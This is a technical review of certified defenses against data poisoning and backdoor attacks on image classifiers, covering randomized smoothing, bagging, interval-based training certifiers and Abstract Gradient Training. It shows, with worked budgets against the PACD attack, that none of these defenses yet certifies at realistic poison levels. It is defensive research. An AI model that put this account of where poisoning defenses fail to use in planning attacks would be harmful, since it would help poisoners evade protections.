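- Gaussian noise was usually the best choice. Uniform and Laplace noise were competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of the absolute pixel changes.
- Random label changes helped only with two classes. On the digits 1 and 7, strong noise on images and labels gave certificates for poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set.

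The method requires 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Small bags reduce the computation needed to train them. With bags of 1,000 images, one epoch for all the CIFAR-10 models covers a million images, the same as 20 epochs on the full training set. With *RAB*, training 1,000 networks would take 1,000 times the computation of training one. But every prediction needs a vote from all the models, so classifying a CIFAR-10 image takes about 1,000 times as much computation as it would with a single network.

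*BagFlip*, an earlier method that Rose and Oprea include as a special case, combines bagging with random changes to individual pixel values and labels. Its certificates cover triggers in the test image, but they hold only if the attacker changes a limited number of pixel values, whatever the size of each change. PACD can change every pixel value slightly, and *BagFlip* can't certify more than bagging does against such an attack.

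### Following every possible poison through training

A deterministic certifier trains a single model and tracks every value its weights could have taken. FullCert, by Lorenz and colleagues, does this with intervals. If the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.001, a pixel value of 0.500 becomes the interval from 0.499 to 0.501. The certifier then runs all of training on intervals instead of numbers, including the forward pass, the gradients and the weight updates.

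Suppose a weight lies between 0.40 and 0.42, its gradient lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The update subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, so the new weight lies between 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.43. After training, the certifier also replaces each pixel of the test image with an interval and computes the possible scores for each label. It certifies the prediction if the correct label scores highest for every combination of weights and pixel values within the intervals.

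The resulting joint guarantee has no error rate from sampling. Rounding errors in the software could in principle break it, though Lorenz and colleagues expect their effect to be negligible. The guarantee covers changes to every training image at once, which is more than PACD needs.

But the intervals never get narrower. In the example, the weight's interval grew from 0.02 to 0.06 in one step. In real training, a weight that is too high tends to have a gradient that pulls it back down. Interval arithmetic misses this correction because it combines the highest weight with the gradient that would push it up further, so the intervals contain many models that no poison could produce. Lorenz and colleagues show for a simplified case that training starts to diverge once the interval for the weights includes the best solution. By their analysis, short training runs with small steps are preferable.

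They tested two small problems with two classes each:

| Dataset | Largest change to each value | Certified accuracy, trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-Moons, points in two interleaved half circles | 0.001 | 75% |
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 0.0001 | 60% |

On the digits, 60% is only slightly better than always returning the same label. The budget of 0.0001 is also tiny. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so an attacker who supplies such files couldn't make a change that small. The pretrained models had higher certified accuracy, but part of it came from clean data the attacker couldn't alter.

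According to Lorenz and colleagues, earlier guarantees that jointly covered training and test data were limited. One method based on randomized smoothing used 100 MNIST digits in pure black and white, and its certificate covered changes to two pixels across all the training images and the test image.

### Abstract Gradient Training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) uses intervals in a similar way but lets the attacker poison only up to n examples. At each training step, the certifier computes how far each example in the batch could push each weight if it were poisoned, then adds up the n largest effects on that weight. The n worst examples may differ from weight to weight, so the totals can be larger than any real attack could achieve.

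The limit n applies to each batch separately. A certificate for 500 poisons per batch also covers an attacker with 500 poisons in the whole dataset, since no batch can contain more than that.

The method can also cover poisons of any size if the developer clips gradients. Clipping limits every component of an example's gradient to a fixed range, so even an extreme training image can have only a bounded effect on each step. This changes the training procedure, and a stricter limit gives stronger guarantees but a less accurate model.

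In the extended 2025 version, Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision the intervals lose. They trained a model with ten weights on 128 points and allowed the attacker to change one label. The weight intervals had a total width of 340 and took about two seconds to compute. An exact optimization method reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes. Most of the width therefore came from the interval calculation rather than the attacker. The exact method is far too slow for an image network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

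On MNIST with altered labels, the interval method took seconds, while the partition ensemble of Levine and Feizi used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours. But the ensemble certified more images at every number of altered labels. When a developer has the compute for many models, voting among them currently gives much better guarantees.

In the experiment closest to PACD's budget, Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a network on retinal scans, leaving out the rarest type of disease. They used a training method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They then added scans of the missing disease, some of which the attacker could have poisoned, and retrained only the network's last layer to distinguish healthy from diseased eyes.

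With about 500 poisoned images per batch of 6,000 and changes of up to 0.02 per pixel value, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before retraining. With stronger poisoning, the developer could no longer prove that the new data had helped. The certificates for changes to the test image were weaker. Certified accuracy fell below 50% when each pixel value could change by up to just 0.009, though the network was very sensitive to such changes even without poison.

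These bounds apply to the last layer, trained on top of features that the attacker couldn't influence. In other experiments, Sosnin and colleagues found that the guarantees weakened as networks became wider or deeper. The method is therefore unlikely to give useful results for a ResNet-20 trained from scratch, which is what PACD attacked.

### Label certificates and denoising

Certificates that cover only altered labels are easier to obtain because the attacker has far fewer options. According to Rose and Oprea, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) added random label changes to the training data of linear classifiers. A formula replaces the repeated training, so the certificate takes little computation. More recent work, including a 2026 paper by Gosch and colleagues on graph neural networks, uses a mathematical approximation of wide networks to certify more complex models. PACD leaves every label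 correct, so a label-only certificate does not cover it.

Diffusion denoising, which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin apply to training images, could make it practical to use more noise. In a scheme like *RAB*'s, the developer could add noise to the training images, denoise them and then train. The theorem would still hold, because the denoiser becomes part of the training procedure. Networks trained on the restored images would probably agree more often, which would raise pA. But denoising can't raise the limit of 2.46σ for 1,000 networks, and at very high noise levels too little of the image remains to restore.

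### The attack's budget and the certified budgets

In PACD's attack on single bird pictures, Mehra and colleagues changed 500 training images by up to 0.06 per pixel value. Most of the certificates above instead limit the Euclidean length of the change. With 3072 pixel values per image, the change to one image has a length of at most 0.06 × √3072, or about 3.3. The change to all 500 images together has a length of at most 3.3 × √500, or about 74.

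These lengths are upper limits calculated from the budget rather than measured. The actual poisons may have been smaller, because the attack may not have used the full allowance on every pixel value, but a certificate has to cover everything the attacker was allowed to do.

| Method | Covers changes to the test image? | What it would take to cover 500 poisons of length 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *RAB* | With noise on the test image | Noise with σ of about 30, using 1,000 networks |
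| Bagging | With noise on the test image | At most 68 images per bag |
| Partition ensembles | With noise on the test image | More than 2,000 parts, with fewer than 25 images each |
| Rose and Oprea | Yes | Very small bags, or noise several times the range of pixel values |
| FullCert, Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | A budget 600 times the one tested on MNIST |
| Abstract Gradient Training, Sosnin and colleagues | Yes | Three times the change per pixel value tested on retinal scans, and a whole network instead of one layer |

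None of these methods has shown a useful guarantee at this budget. For *RAB*, σ = 30 means noise 30 times as large as the whole range of pixel values. With σ = 1, its guarantee couldn't cover even one image poisoned by a change of length 3.3. It would cover all 500 poisoned images only if the attacker changed each by no more than 0.11, which is about 0.002 per pixel value, or half a step in an ordinary image file.

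Rose and Oprea's method would need much less noise, but still too much. A bag of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would contain about ten of the poisons, with a total length of about 10.5. Even if every model agreed, hiding a change of that length would take a σ of more than 4, while the largest they used on CIFAR-10 was 0.75.

Bagging and partition ensembles come closest to certifying against this attack, because their guarantees hold however much each poisoned picture is changed. A developer could cover all 500 poisoned pictures by training each network on a random bag of 20 pictures. But a bag of 20 contains on average only two pictures of each class, and the leading label would need to beat the runner-up by more than 36 percentage points of the vote. Networks trained from scratch on so few pictures are unlikely to agree that often.

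Existing methods are even further from certifying against the attack on the whole ship class. It poisons a tenth of the training set, so bagging could certify against it only with bags of six images or fewer, which is less than one image for each of the ten classes. The total length of the poison is about 112, so *RAB* would need even more noise than for the attack on single birds.

Pretrained features might make very small bags practical. A simple classifier trained on informative features from an existing network may need only a few examples per class, so bags of 20 could give accurate models. Adding noise to the test image would then add a radius guarantee. Rose and Oprea trained all their networks from random weights, so their results don't show how well this would work. The guarantee would hold only if the attacker had not influenced the data used to pretrain the network.
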